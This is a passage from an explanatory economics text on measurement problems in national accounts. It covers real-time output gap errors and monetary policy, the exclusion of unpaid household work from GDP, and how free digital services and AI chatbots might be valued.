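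Where do such errors come from? Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, took eight common methods of separating the trend in output from the business cycle. They applied each one to American data exactly as they stood in every quarter from 1966 to 1997, then again to the data available in early 2000. Five of the eight give a fair picture:

| Method | Typical revision (points) | Typical size of final gap (points) | Quarters with the wrong sign |
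|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 5.12 | 3.87 | 49% |
| Straight-line trend with a break in 1973 | 1.78 | 2.58 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smooth, flexible trend) | 1.83 | 1.65 | 41% |
| Harvey–Clark model (trend growth drifts) | 1.82 | 2.17 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets model (the same, plus inflation) | 2.17 | 1.95 | 41% |

The revisions are about as large as the output gaps themselves. With most of the methods, an official would have been wrong more than a third of the time even about whether the economy was above or below potential. The Fed staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s, which drew on judgement as well as statistics, needed revisions of a similar size.

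Corrections to GDP explain the smaller part of the changes in the estimated gap. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, replacing the original data with revised data up to the same quarter typically moved the gap by 0.66 points, while adding later quarters moved it by 1.60. When growth slows, a statistician can't tell whether a recession has begun or the long-run trend has slowed until data for more quarters arrive. The 2002 journal version keeps this conclusion, so flawless GDP figures would have left most of the problem in place.

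The two-sector example suggests that inflation data should, in principle, help to locate the gap. But the Gerlach–Smets model, which adds an equation for inflation to the Harvey–Clark model, did worse than the original. The extra equation has more coefficients to estimate, and those estimates kept shifting as new data came in. This is the same problem as mistaking a link of 0.25 for one of 0.2.

Reading these estimates as ranges rather than single numbers helps, but less than one might hope. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues, fairly, that an estimate can still be informative if the outcome falls within its stated margin of error. For two of the models that Orphanides and van Norden tested, however, the revisions were larger than the stated margins allowed. The margins for the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models were accurate, but they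 were so wide that they included zero in virtually every quarter for three decades, and an official relying on them could not have known whether to raise or cut interest rates.

The word "final" is also imprecise for any of these data. Kozicki (2004) notes in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?* that statisticians may eventually replace even old figures with better ones.

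### The inflation of the 1970s

American inflation began climbing in the late 1960s and got much worse in the 1970s. Taylor had applied his rule to that period with modern data and found that the Fed had kept rates well below it, which suggested that following the rule would have prevented the inflation. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the exercise with the figures the government published at the time and found that the rule gave interest rates close to those the Fed set.

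The difference comes mostly from the output gap. In 1969 the official estimate of output relative to potential was about 2 points lower than modern estimates. By 1975 the error exceeded 10 points. Up to 5 points of that error came from the national accounts, which had recorded too little output during and after the recession.

The rest came from overestimates of potential output. The economy had grown by 4.2 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and in 1970 government economists assumed that potential would grow by 4.3 percent. Output grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1998. The economists lowered their assumption in steps and reached 3 percent only in 1979. They also took 4 percent as the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation is stable, whereas later estimates put it at about 6 percent. By the rule of thumb then in use, each point of unemployment corresponded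 to three points of output, so this mistake alone widened the estimated gap by about six points.

Orphanides shows how much inflation an error like that could produce. In a steady state, the interest rate after inflation has to equal its normal level, which the Taylor rule sets at 2 percent. The two remaining terms must then cancel:

0.5(p − 2) + 0.5y = 0

If officials persistently estimate that output is 6 percent below potential when it is at potential, inflation settles at 8 percent instead of 2, even if the central bank follows its interest-rate rule faithfully.

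The FOMC's records show that members reasoned from the gap. In August 1970, with inflation still above 4 percent, the committee at one point split six to six on whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because the forecasts implied a gap of 5.5 to 6 percent by the following spring, and the committee eased. In May 1975, the staff advised that there was so much slack that growth could run considerably faster without much effect on prices. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the decade, later said that the delay in recognising the higher natural rate and slower productivity growth was a major cause of the inflation.

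Taylor's rival explanation, as *The Taylor Rule* summarises it, is that the Fed before 1979 raised its rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, so real borrowing costs fell as inflation climbed. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, answers that the Fed responded strongly to the inflation forecasts it had, both before and after 1979. The two findings can be reconciled, because staff who believed in a large gap forecast too little inflation. Even if the Fed responded fully to those forecasts, its response would look weak when compared with the inflation that followed.

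One weakness of the 8 percent calculation is that it assumes officials never learn. Janet Yellen, a Fed governor in the 1990s, objected in 2002 that real policymakers revise their view of the economy whenever their forecasts fail. The Fed may have done so even in the 1970s. In 1976 it kept its rate about two points above what the rule gave on official figures, just before the government cut its estimate of potential output by four percent. The evidence that officials badly misjudged the gap is very strong, but the evidence on how much of the decade's inflation this caused is weaker, since a central bank that cared more about rising prices could have stopped trusting its gap estimates sooner.

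Rules for setting interest rates may still be useful. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, compared interest rates in nine countries with those that several rules would have prescribed using the data available at the time, and found that economies were more stable when policy stayed closer to the rules. But causation may also run the other way, with crises driving central banks away from the rules.

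### Greenspan and the productivity figures

In the 1990s the error was in the opposite direction, and this time the Fed's chairman suspected it. In 1994 and 1995, some FOMC members and staff estimated the natural rate of unemployment at around 6 percent. By the autumn of 1996, unemployment was close to 5 percent, and by the usual reasoning inflation would soon rise.

Greenspan argued that the official productivity figures had to be too low. A firm's labour cost per unit of output rises at roughly the rate of pay growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If pay rises by 3.5 percent and productivity by 1 percent, unit labour costs rise by 2.5 percent, and firms that raise prices by only 2 percent should see margins shrink. In 1996 price increases were modest, yet profits were healthy. Fed staff also broke the figures down by industry and found that recorded productivity had been falling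 for years in parts of the service sector, which was hard to believe. Greenspan was inferring a badly measured quantity from better-measured ones, much as in the two-sector example.

The committee left its rate unchanged that September. By 2000 unemployment was down to 4 percent, inflation had stayed roughly where the Fed wanted it, and statisticians had revised productivity growth upwards. The Congressional Budget Office had lowered its estimate of the natural rate of unemployment from 6.0 percent in 1995 to 5.2 percent.

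Greenspan was right about productivity, but it is less clear that the Fed's policy was ideal throughout. At a Brookings Institution meeting in 2002, after the stock market collapse, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Robert Gordon suggested that higher rates in the late 1990s might have softened the boom and the slump that followed. Alice Rivlin, who had sat on the FOMC at the time, disagreed, pointing to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The episode is also a poor guide to when officials should overrule their statistics. Officials in the early 1970s also believed that the economy had room to grow, but they overestimated how much, and they held to that belief for years despite the evidence from inflation.

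### Rules that need less knowledge

The paper under discussion at that meeting proposed relying less on anyone's judgement of the gap. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, recommend a "difference rule", which sets the change in the interest rate instead of its level:

f(t) = f(t−1) + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

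Here f is the federal funds rate and the periods are quarters. If inflation is one point above target and unemployment has risen by 0.1 points, the rule changes the rate by 0.35 − 0.60, a cut of a quarter of a point. Neither potential output nor the natural rate of unemployment appears in the formula, so errors in estimating them can't affect the result. If the interest rate is too low, inflation stays above target and the rule keeps raising the rate.

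Orphanides and Williams tested the rule in three small models of the American economy. They compared it with a more flexible rule that does use estimates of the natural rates and is tuned to work best when those estimates are correct. The score is a weighted sum of the variability of inflation, unemployment and interest rates, so a lower score is better. An error size of 1 matches their baseline estimate of how wrong past estimates of the natural rates had been.

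| Model | Difference rule | Tuned rule, no error | Error size 1 | Error size 2 | Error size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.46 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| More forward-looking | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Backward-looking | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

In the baseline model, the difference rule performs about 19 percent worse than the tuned rule if the estimates are perfect, but it protects against errors of ordinary size, which nearly quadruple the loss under the tuned rule. Officials who are unsure how large their errors are should therefore assume they are larger than they think. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, had already found that rules of this kind carry over well between four other models, while more complicated rules tend to fail outside the model they were designed for.

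In the model in the bottom row, people expect inflation to continue as before, whatever the central bank is likely to do. There, the difference rule more than doubles the loss when there is no error, and reduces it only when the error is three times the baseline. How much extra loss a government should accept to guard against bad estimates therefore depends on how people form expectations, which economists also have to estimate. Even in this model, the central bank should respond less strongly to the gap when errors are larger.

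Yellen also recalled that in late 1994 her colleagues on the FOMC wanted to keep raising rates until they saw the economy slow. She worried that this approach, which resembles the difference rule, could overshoot because rate rises take so long to work. She found the ordinary Taylor rule a useful corrective, since it suggested a rate of around 6 percent. She calculated that the difference rule would have pushed the federal funds rate above 10 percent by 1996, simply because unemployment was falling, though she conceded that the economy would have responded to the higher rates along the way. Jonathan Parker, another discussant, thought that economists should try harder to estimate the natural rate. He showed that an estimate based on the age structure of the workforce barely changed with hindsight.

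In the 1980s James Tobin and several other economists favoured avoiding the gap in another way, by targeting steady growth of national output in current dollars. This also protects policy from errors in the deflator, which don't change the current-dollar total. But someone still has to choose the growth rate. If a central bank aims for 5 percent when the economy can sustain 3 percent real growth, inflation will be about 2 percent. If sustainable growth then falls to 1 percent without anyone noticing, inflation will rise to about 4 percent.

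## Why is unpaid household work left out?

The SNA leaves most of the work people do at home out of the figures by putting it outside the production boundary. The errors that misled the Fed in the 1970s were different because they concerned production that statisticians were trying to measure. The SNA counts goods that households produce for their own use, but generally not services. Home-grown tomatoes count even if the family eats them all, but cooking them for dinner does not. The exceptions are the housing that owners provide to themselves and the work of paid domestic staff.

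### The SNA's reasons

The 2008 edition of the SNA gives three reasons for the rule. These services are very hard to value meaningfully, households produce them in relative isolation from the market, and including them would make the accounts less useful for economic policy.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis says on its page *Household Production Economic Statistics* that unpaid household work is left out of GDP because market transactions don't track it. But they don't track the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves either, and the Bureau includes that in GDP. The Bureau has also estimated the value of household production, outside GDP, for nearly thirty years, but these estimates are less reliable than the ones for housing. A statistician can look up what similar houses rent for, but few households pay anyone to cook dinner, so the estimated value depends heavily on which price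 the statistician picks.

The argument that household work is isolated from the market is the weakest of the three reasons. It is based on timing. A farmer can decide after the harvest whether to sell the potatoes or eat them, so the family's potatoes are closely tied to the market, while a household that cooks a meal has already decided to eat it. But whether people cook at all depends a great deal on the job market, as *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022) found for the pandemic. The employment rate of American women fell by 3 percentage points in 2020. Women without jobs did about nine hours more household work a week than women with jobs, so the national total rose from 300 billion hours to 308 billion. In the recession of 2008–09, when women's employment rate fell by only 1 point and men lost more of the jobs, total hours were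 flat.

The policy argument for leaving out housework is better. If cooking at home counted as production, everyone who cooked would be self-employed, and hardly anyone could be unemployed. Statisticians could avoid this by defining employment separately, but home cooking would still bring in no money. A laid-off waiter who starts cooking for his family replaces some of the lost meals, but he can't pay rent with them, and the government can't tax them. A central bank that watched a total including home cooking would see a smaller slump than the fall in spending, and spending drives inflation. But homeowners' imputed rent brings in no money either, and statisticians count it.

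### Reid's test and the housekeeper

Counting household work requires a way to distinguish it from the rest of life. Margaret Reid proposed a test in her 1934 book, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, still uses a version of it. Under the ONS version, a household service counts as work if it "could be produced by a third person hired on the market" and be just as useful to the family.

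Cooking dinner passes this test because someone else could be paid to do it. Eating dinner and practising the piano fail, since hiring someone to do them would not feed you or teach you to play. Care is harder to classify. A nanny can read a bedtime story, so statisticians count the reading as work, even though the child may not find it as good as a parent's.

The best-known example of this exclusion comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who pointed out in 1920 that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. If he had been paying the housekeeper 30,000 a year and stops after the wedding, national income falls by 30,000 a year, even though the same work is still being done.

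| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the firm | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Paid housekeeping | 30,000 | 0 |
| **GDP** | **130,000** | **100,000** |
| Unpaid housekeeping | 0 | 30,000 |
| **GDP plus household work** | **130,000** | **130,000** |

GDP doesn't recover when the husband spends the 30,000 he saves. The housekeeper used to spend that money in the shops, and now the couple does, so sales of everything else stay at 100,000. Statisticians impute rent so that GDP won't change when a tenant buys the house, but they make no such correction when an employer marries the housekeeper.

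### Waring's critique

Marilyn Waring, who had chaired the public expenditure committee of New Zealand's parliament, made the exclusion a political issue with *If Women Counted* (1988). She described a girl in Zimbabwe who started her day at four in the morning by walking miles to fetch water, and whom the statistics classed as economically inactive. She also described an American serviceman whose pay counted toward GDP while he waited underground for an order to fire a nuclear missile. Waring argued that governments give money and attention to what they count, so leaving out most of women's work leads them to neglect the people who do it. For example, if a hospital discharges patients two days early and their relatives nurse them at home, the accounts show the hospital's lower costs but not the relatives' work.

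Statisticians replied that governments use the accounts mainly to manage employment and inflation, which depend on paid work and spending, so the boundary should follow the market. That seems right for GDP itself, but a government designing a policy on elder care still needs some figure for the care that families provide. Statisticians have also widened the boundary since Waring wrote. The 1993 edition of the SNA treated water as a good that households supply to themselves, so the girl's walk now counts in principle, though cooking with the water does not.

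The usual compromise is a satellite account, a supplementary account that is consistent with the main ones but doesn't change GDP.

### How to price an hour of housework

The American account begins with the American Time Use Survey, which collects about 9,000 diaries a year, each covering one person's day. Statisticians pick out the activities that pass Reid's test and scale the hours up to the whole population. The value added of household production is then

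value added = (wage × hours) + services of household durables

where the second term is roughly what it would cost to rent the cookers, washing machines and cars. For 2020, Bridgman and colleagues multiplied 308 billion hours by $12.71, the average hourly pay of household workers, which gives $3.9 trillion. Durables added $1.4 trillion.

That wage is a replacement cost, meaning what the household would have to pay someone else to do the work. The alternative is opportunity cost, or what the person could have earned in the same time. Take a lawyer who earns $80 an hour and a shop assistant who earns $16, each of whom spends ten hours a week cooking and cleaning:

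| | Replacement cost at $13 an hour | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $130 | $800 |
| Shop assistant | $130 | $160 |
| **Total** | **$260** | **$960** |

Opportunity cost may help to predict whether the lawyer or the shop assistant will hire a cleaner. It is an odd measure of output, because it values the lawyer's omelette at five times the shop assistant's. It also needs an invented wage for anyone who is retired. National accountants value other services at what they sell for, which favours replacement cost. In its *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, the international working group that oversees the SNA (ISWGNA) therefore warns against using the wages of highly qualified people to value tasks such as preparing meals.

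Either way, the statistician values the time spent rather than the work done. The working group assumes that productivity in unpaid work never changes, because there is no agreed way to measure it. If a family buys a dishwasher and halves its washing-up time, its measured output of washing up also halves, apart from a small addition for the machine.

The choice of wage matters just as much. Between 2019 and 2020 the pay of household workers rose 16 percent, from $10.93 to $12.71 an hour, while hours of work at home rose by less than 3 percent. Bridgman and colleagues conclude that household production cushioned the pandemic recession even after adjusting for inflation. But they used a general price index for services, which rose much more slowly than that wage, so most of the increase they record as real output came from higher pay. People did do more work at home, and this cushioned the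 recession, but probably by less than they estimate.

### Why the American and British totals differ

The latest American estimates come from Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*. The values for each service in 2024 add up to about $5.65 trillion, which is 19 percent of GDP, or 16 percent of GDP with household production included. Preparing meals is the largest item, at $1.37 trillion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, used the same time-use survey in *Unpaid Household Work* (2026) and estimated a total of at least $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion.

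The British figure is far higher. ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK*, published in November 2026, values unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52 percent of GDP.

Estimates of the value of unpaid household work are nearly three times as large relative to GDP in Britain as in the United States, partly because the two countries use different methods. For most services, Britain's Office for National Statistics measures what households consume, such as loads of washing, miles travelled or hours of childcare. It multiplies these amounts by a market price and subtracts the value of the goods used up. The two methods give similar results for cooking, at 4.4 percent of GDP in Britain and 4.7 percent in the United States.

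The two accounts measure transport differently. Bridgman counts only trips that support other household work, such as driving to the supermarket, and values the driver's time at a household worker's wage. ONS counts any trip people make by driving, walking or cycling themselves if a paid ride could have replaced it, and taxi fares are among the prices it uses. It also counts riding in a self-driving car, because someone has to supervise. Its total for transport is £458 billion, or about 16 percent of GDP, compared with 3 percent in Bridgman's American account. This difference explains around 13 of the 33 percentage points between the two countries.

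Childcare widens the gap further. American statisticians count an hour of childcare only when it is the parent's main activity. If a baby naps while its father works from home, they record paid work and no childcare. ONS instead counts the hours children spend in someone's care. In 2019, the average British child under five spent 720 of the year's 8,760 hours in formal care. Apart from time that children spend alone, ONS treats the rest as unpaid childcare and values it at what childminders charge per child, so a parent minding three children for an hour provides three hours of care.

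Both approaches are defensible. A parent at home with a sleeping baby can't go out without paying a sitter, but being on call usually pays less than active work. The British total also depends on smaller decisions. In December 2025, the ONS had put household services at 61 percent of GDP for 2023. Most of the drop to 52 percent probably comes from a review of which purchases count as inputs, which lowered the estimates as far back as 2005. Neither country's percentage means much unless the reader knows the method behind it, although changes within one consistent series are more informative.

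### What happened to growth when women took paid jobs

The exclusion affects measured growth whenever work moves between home and market. If a mother takes a job paying $30,000 and sends her child to a nursery for $12,000, GDP rises by $42,000, assuming the nursery's fee is all value added. The family gives up childcare worth $12,000 and housework worth $6,000, which statisticians don't subtract. Total production has therefore risen by $24,000, a little over half the recorded gain.

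The share of American women in paid work has risen by roughly 20 percentage points in six decades, according to Leeds University Business School's *When unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care get a dollar value*. Single parents' earnings rose sharply over that time, but they gave up so much unpaid work that they made no net gain relative to married parents.

Bridgman and colleagues estimated the effect on the national totals:

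| $ billion, current prices | 1965 | 2020 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 742 | 20,894 | 6.3% |
| GDP plus household production | 1,020 | 26,211 | 6.1% |
| Addition to GDP | 37% | 25% | |

GDP grew 28-fold over those 55 years and the wider total about 26-fold. Leaving out household work therefore overstated growth by just under 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to change the history of American growth. The pandemic also made household production unusually large relative to GDP in 2020. In 2019 it would have added only 22 percent to GDP. In Britain, the ONS's older figures show GDP growing by 47 percent from 2014 to 2023 and the wider total by 46 percent. Fewer British women were still moving into paid work by then.

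Bridgman doubts that much of the decline came from restaurants and cleaning firms taking over the work housewives used to do. Households still accounted for 67 percent of American consumption of meal services in 2024, down from 71 percent in 2003, and 55 percent of the category that includes housework, down from 58. Those figures begin after the biggest changes, but Bridgman also cites research covering a longer period, which found that market services grew mostly in fields such as health care, where households never did much of the work. When a woman became a nurse, she added hospital care to GDP, but her family may have eaten simpler dinners and lived in a less clean house. GDP overstates the gain in that case too, because it never counted the lost housework.

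Work can also move out of the money economy and into households. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) points out that new technology often causes this shift, as the washing machine did with commercial laundry and as AI may do with some paid services. GDP then tends to understate growth.

### What the 2025 SNA changed

The 2025 SNA leaves unpaid household services outside GDP. It covers them in a chapter on measuring well-being, as one of several ways to extend the accounts. The chapter divides the work into seven services, from childcare to shopping, and includes a suggested table that lists them beside their market equivalents, such as home cooking next to restaurants. Bridgman's 2026 estimates use both the seven categories and the table.

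British statisticians regretted that a draft did not directly recommend which of these measures countries should produce, according to their comments in the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statisticians Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics Papers* (2024). A shared list of services does not make the estimates comparable either. The British figure for transport, one of the seven services, is five times the American one as a share of GDP.

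## How are free digital services counted?

People pay nobody for a web search, just as they pay nobody for a dinner they cook at home, so statisticians record no household spending on it. But a company produces the search with paid engineers and expensive servers, and advertisers cover the cost. The service therefore enters the accounts, but only as part of the price of other products.

Suppose a shoemaker pays a search engine 10 for advertising and sells shoes to households for 100, and neither firm buys anything else. Statisticians treat the advertising as an intermediate input to the shoes, like tyres sold to a carmaker. The shoemaker's value added is 90 and the search engine's is 10, so GDP is 100, the price of the shoes. The accounts record household consumption of web search as zero. If the search engine doubles its number of users but still earns 10 from advertising, GDP stays at 100.

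How a service is funded can also change GDP. Suppose the search engine drops advertising and charges households 10 instead. If the shoemaker passes on its savings and sells the shoes for 90, GDP is still 100. If it keeps charging 100 and takes the extra 10 as profit, GDP in current prices rises to 110, although households have the same shoes and searches as before.

Some free services carry no advertising. A nonprofit runs Wikipedia, for example. National accountants value nonprofits that serve households by what they cost to run, as they do government offices. Wikipedia's salaries and server bills therefore count as consumption, but the work of its volunteer editors does not.

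Free products can also replace paid ones. *GDP-B*, a set of conference slides by Brynjolfsson (2025), gives the example of photography. People took 80 billion photographs in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of each fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Spending on film and developing largely vanished from GDP. Total GDP need not have fallen, because people could spend the money on other things and film workers could take other jobs, but it didn't rise to reflect the 1.5 trillion extra photographs.

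### Free content as barter

One way to fill the gap is to treat free content as barter, in which users exchange their attention for the content. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2017) do this in *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*. In the shoe example, households would sell 10 of attention to the search engine and use it to buy 10 of web search, raising consumption to 110. GDP would also be 110, because the shoemaker would still add 90 and the search engine 10, and households would add 10 by looking at advertisements. Statisticians already do something similar for bank accounts without fees.

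Nakamura and his co-authors value free content by what it costs to produce. Including it in GDP would have raised American growth from 1.42 to 1.53 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. The effect is small partly because free websites displaced free or cheap print, which advertisers had also paid for.

The usual objection to the barter approach is that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, not how much each one enjoys the content. A programme that a million people love can earn the same as one that a million people leave on in the background. That is a serious problem for a measure of welfare, but less so for GDP, which values schools and police patrols at cost as well. If statisticians want to include free content in GDP, barter seems the best fit, because it uses the same kind of valuation as the rest of the accounts.

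### What people would accept to go without

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure the benefit to users directly as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. For a free service, the whole value to users is surplus.

Researchers recruited about 2,900 American Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017 and asked each to make one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. One in every 200 people would get what they chose, and those who had accepted money were paid only after the researchers checked that they had stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since anyone willing to give up Facebook for $50 would lose out by refusing $60.

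As the offer rises, fewer people keep Facebook, and a curve fitted to their answers gives the offer at which half would give it up. This median was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the value really fell.

For other services the economists ran much larger surveys, with about 65,000 responses, but no money changed hands. These surveys asked people about losing a whole category of service for a year:

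| Category | Median, 2016 | Median, 2017 | 95% range, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947–22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886–10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687–5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940–1,490 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240–432 |

With online shopping, music and messaging included, the 2017 medians add up to about $32,000 a person, more than half of GDP per person. The figure for search is hard to believe, according to *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The economists suggest that many people need search engines for their jobs. If so, the answers partly measure salaries, which GDP already includes.

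The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2017, the median Facebook user would accept $38 to give it up for a month, or about $450 a year at that rate, yet giving up all social media for a year was valued at only $322, partly because the Facebook sample contained only Facebook users. People also say they would pay far less for a free service than they would accept to lose it. In Brynjolfsson's preliminary results from newer surveys, 24 digital categories are worth $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, which is a third of the total for eight categories in 2017.

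Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that year-to-year changes matter more than levels, and that a constant bias does not affect those changes. This is reasonable in principle, but the estimated value of email rose by 37 percent between their two surveys, and no obvious change to email in 2017 explains the increase. The ranges for the two years overlap, so much of the increase may be noise.

### GDP-B

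An article by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), also called *GDP-B*, combines these valuations with the national accounts. The B stands for benefits. The simpler of its two methods adds to GDP the money that users would need to make up for losing a free service:

T = GDP + m × N

GDP-B growth = (T₁ / T₀) / P

Here m is the sum each user would need to give up the service for a year, N is the number of users, and P is the rise in the GDP deflator between year 0 and year 1. Growth is a ratio, so 1.29 means 29 percent growth.

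A 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues applies this to Facebook from 2003, just before its launch, to 2017. Pooling both years of the experiment gives a median value of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. For 202 million American users, that comes to $102 billion. Adding it raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion, and real growth over the 14 years from 28.8 to 29.5 percent, an extra 0.05 percentage points a year.

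The other method treats the launch of a product as a fall in its price. Before Facebook existed nobody could use it, as if its price had been too high for anyone to pay. Economists call the lowest such price the reservation price. The addition to growth is

(γw₀ − w₁) × N / [Y₀ × (γ + P)]

where w₀ is the reservation price in 2003 dollars, w₁ is the $506 valuation, γ is the rise in consumer prices (1.30), P is the rise in the GDP deflator (1.31) and Y₀ is GDP in 2003, $11.51 trillion. The draft estimates w₀ at $2,152 by extending the demand curve to the point where nobody keeps Facebook. The top line is then ($2,798 − $506) × 202 million, or $463 billion, and the bottom line is $30 trillion. The result is 1.54 points over the whole period, or 0.11 points a year.

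The result depends almost entirely on a reservation price for Facebook that nobody has ever observed. The draft also considers a more cautious figure of $780, which cuts the addition from 1.5 points to 0.3. Including the most extreme offers raises the estimated reservation price, w₀, to $8,126 and the addition to 6.8 points.

A more basic objection is that GDP leaves out consumer surplus for everything else too, from medicine to tap water. In the 2019 experiments, people ranked a year without toilets at home as a worse loss than earning $20,000 less. Counting the surplus from Facebook but not from plumbing makes digital services look more important than they are. Brynjolfsson's team has started surveying people about 264 ordinary items, from eggs to health insurance, which would make the measure consistent. The result would be a measure of welfare, and central banks and tax offices would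 still need GDP.

The objection is weaker for GDP growth than for the level of GDP. When a paid product gets cheaper, the deflator falls and real GDP rises, so the accounts pick up some of the buyers' gain. A service that has always been free has no price to fall, so the accounts can't pick up its users' gain this way. But statisticians also miss much of the gain when a new paid product appears.

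Diane Coyle argues in an interview on the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP* (2025) that GDP-B also needs to account for people's limited time. An evening spent on Facebook can't be spent watching television or seeing friends. The experiments also ask each person to give up a service while everyone else keeps using it. In a Dutch laboratory, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, mainly because friends, family and classmates all used it to arrange things. If they had all left together, they could probably have used another app instead.

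### Could free services explain the productivity slowdown?

American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social media and free maps spread in those same years, so some economists suspected that productivity was still growing quickly but the statistics didn't capture it. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for 11 years would have made GDP in 2015 about 17 percent, or roughly $3 trillion, higher.

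Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors grow. If statisticians understated growth by half a point in both periods, the true rates would be 3.3 and 1.8 percent, and the slowdown would be just as large. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that statisticians had understated improvements in computer hardware. But they had also done so before 2004, when more of the hardware was made in America, so correcting the error makes the slowdown slightly worse. The economists also argued that free services mostly help people get more out of their own time. That makes people better off without making firms more productive, and the economists judged the gain too small to make up for the slowdown.

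Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), tested the idea in four ways.

He began by comparing countries. If the statistics were missing digital output, the slowdown should have been worst in the countries that used or produced the most digital technology. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much of this technology they used or produced.

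Then he collected published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet and related technology. The largest came to less than a third of the missing output.

Syverson also looked at the industries that would have had to produce the missing output. Information industries make up only about 4 to 5 percent of American GDP. If they alone had produced missing output worth 17 percent of GDP, their true size would have been more than four times what the statistics show. He used a wider group of digital industries, which would have had to grow several times as fast as recorded to explain even a modest share of the gap.

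Finally, he compared GDP with GDI, the total measured from incomes. If firms pay people to make products and then give those products away, the wages should appear in GDI while the products are missing from GDP. GDI was higher than GDP on average after 2004, but the gap opened before the slowdown began, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

The comparison with consumer surplus now looks like the least secure of the four. The 2017 valuations, at $32,000 a person, would total over $6 trillion for 200 million people, twice the missing output. But people already had search engines and email in 2004, so only the increase since then could help explain the slowdown, and Syverson's other tests don't depend on what people say a search engine is worth. The other methods of valuing free services also explain little of the slowdown, most of which was almost certainly real. The barter approach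 adds 0.11 points a year to growth after 2005 and 0.07 points in the decade before, so it accounts for 0.04 points of a 1.5-point slowdown. The GDP-B estimates imply that closing the gap would take 14 to 30 new services as valuable as Facebook.

### Free chatbots

Free AI chatbots raise the same questions, but they can add even less to GDP than advertising-funded search, whose cost is included in the price of advertised goods such as shoes. Suppose an AI company spends 10 of its investors' money on computing from a data centre to serve its free users. The data centre's value added is 10 and the AI company's is −10, so together they add nothing to GDP, unless statisticians count some of the spending as investment.

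A larger share of ChatGPT users pay now than a year or two ago. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) put the share at around 3 percent in May 2025, based on 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users, though those figures give nearly 4 percent. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one subscriber for every twelve users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The newer count includes business plans, so the share of individuals who pay is somewhat lower.

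Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to value the free versions. Statisticians could count what the service costs to provide, or use the price of the paid version. At $20 a month, use by 1.1 billion free users would be valued at $264 billion a year, but these users have chosen not to pay that price. The remaining option is to use choice experiments.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The last row below repeats their calculation with the median instead of the mean:

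| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year, using the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Surplus per year, using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

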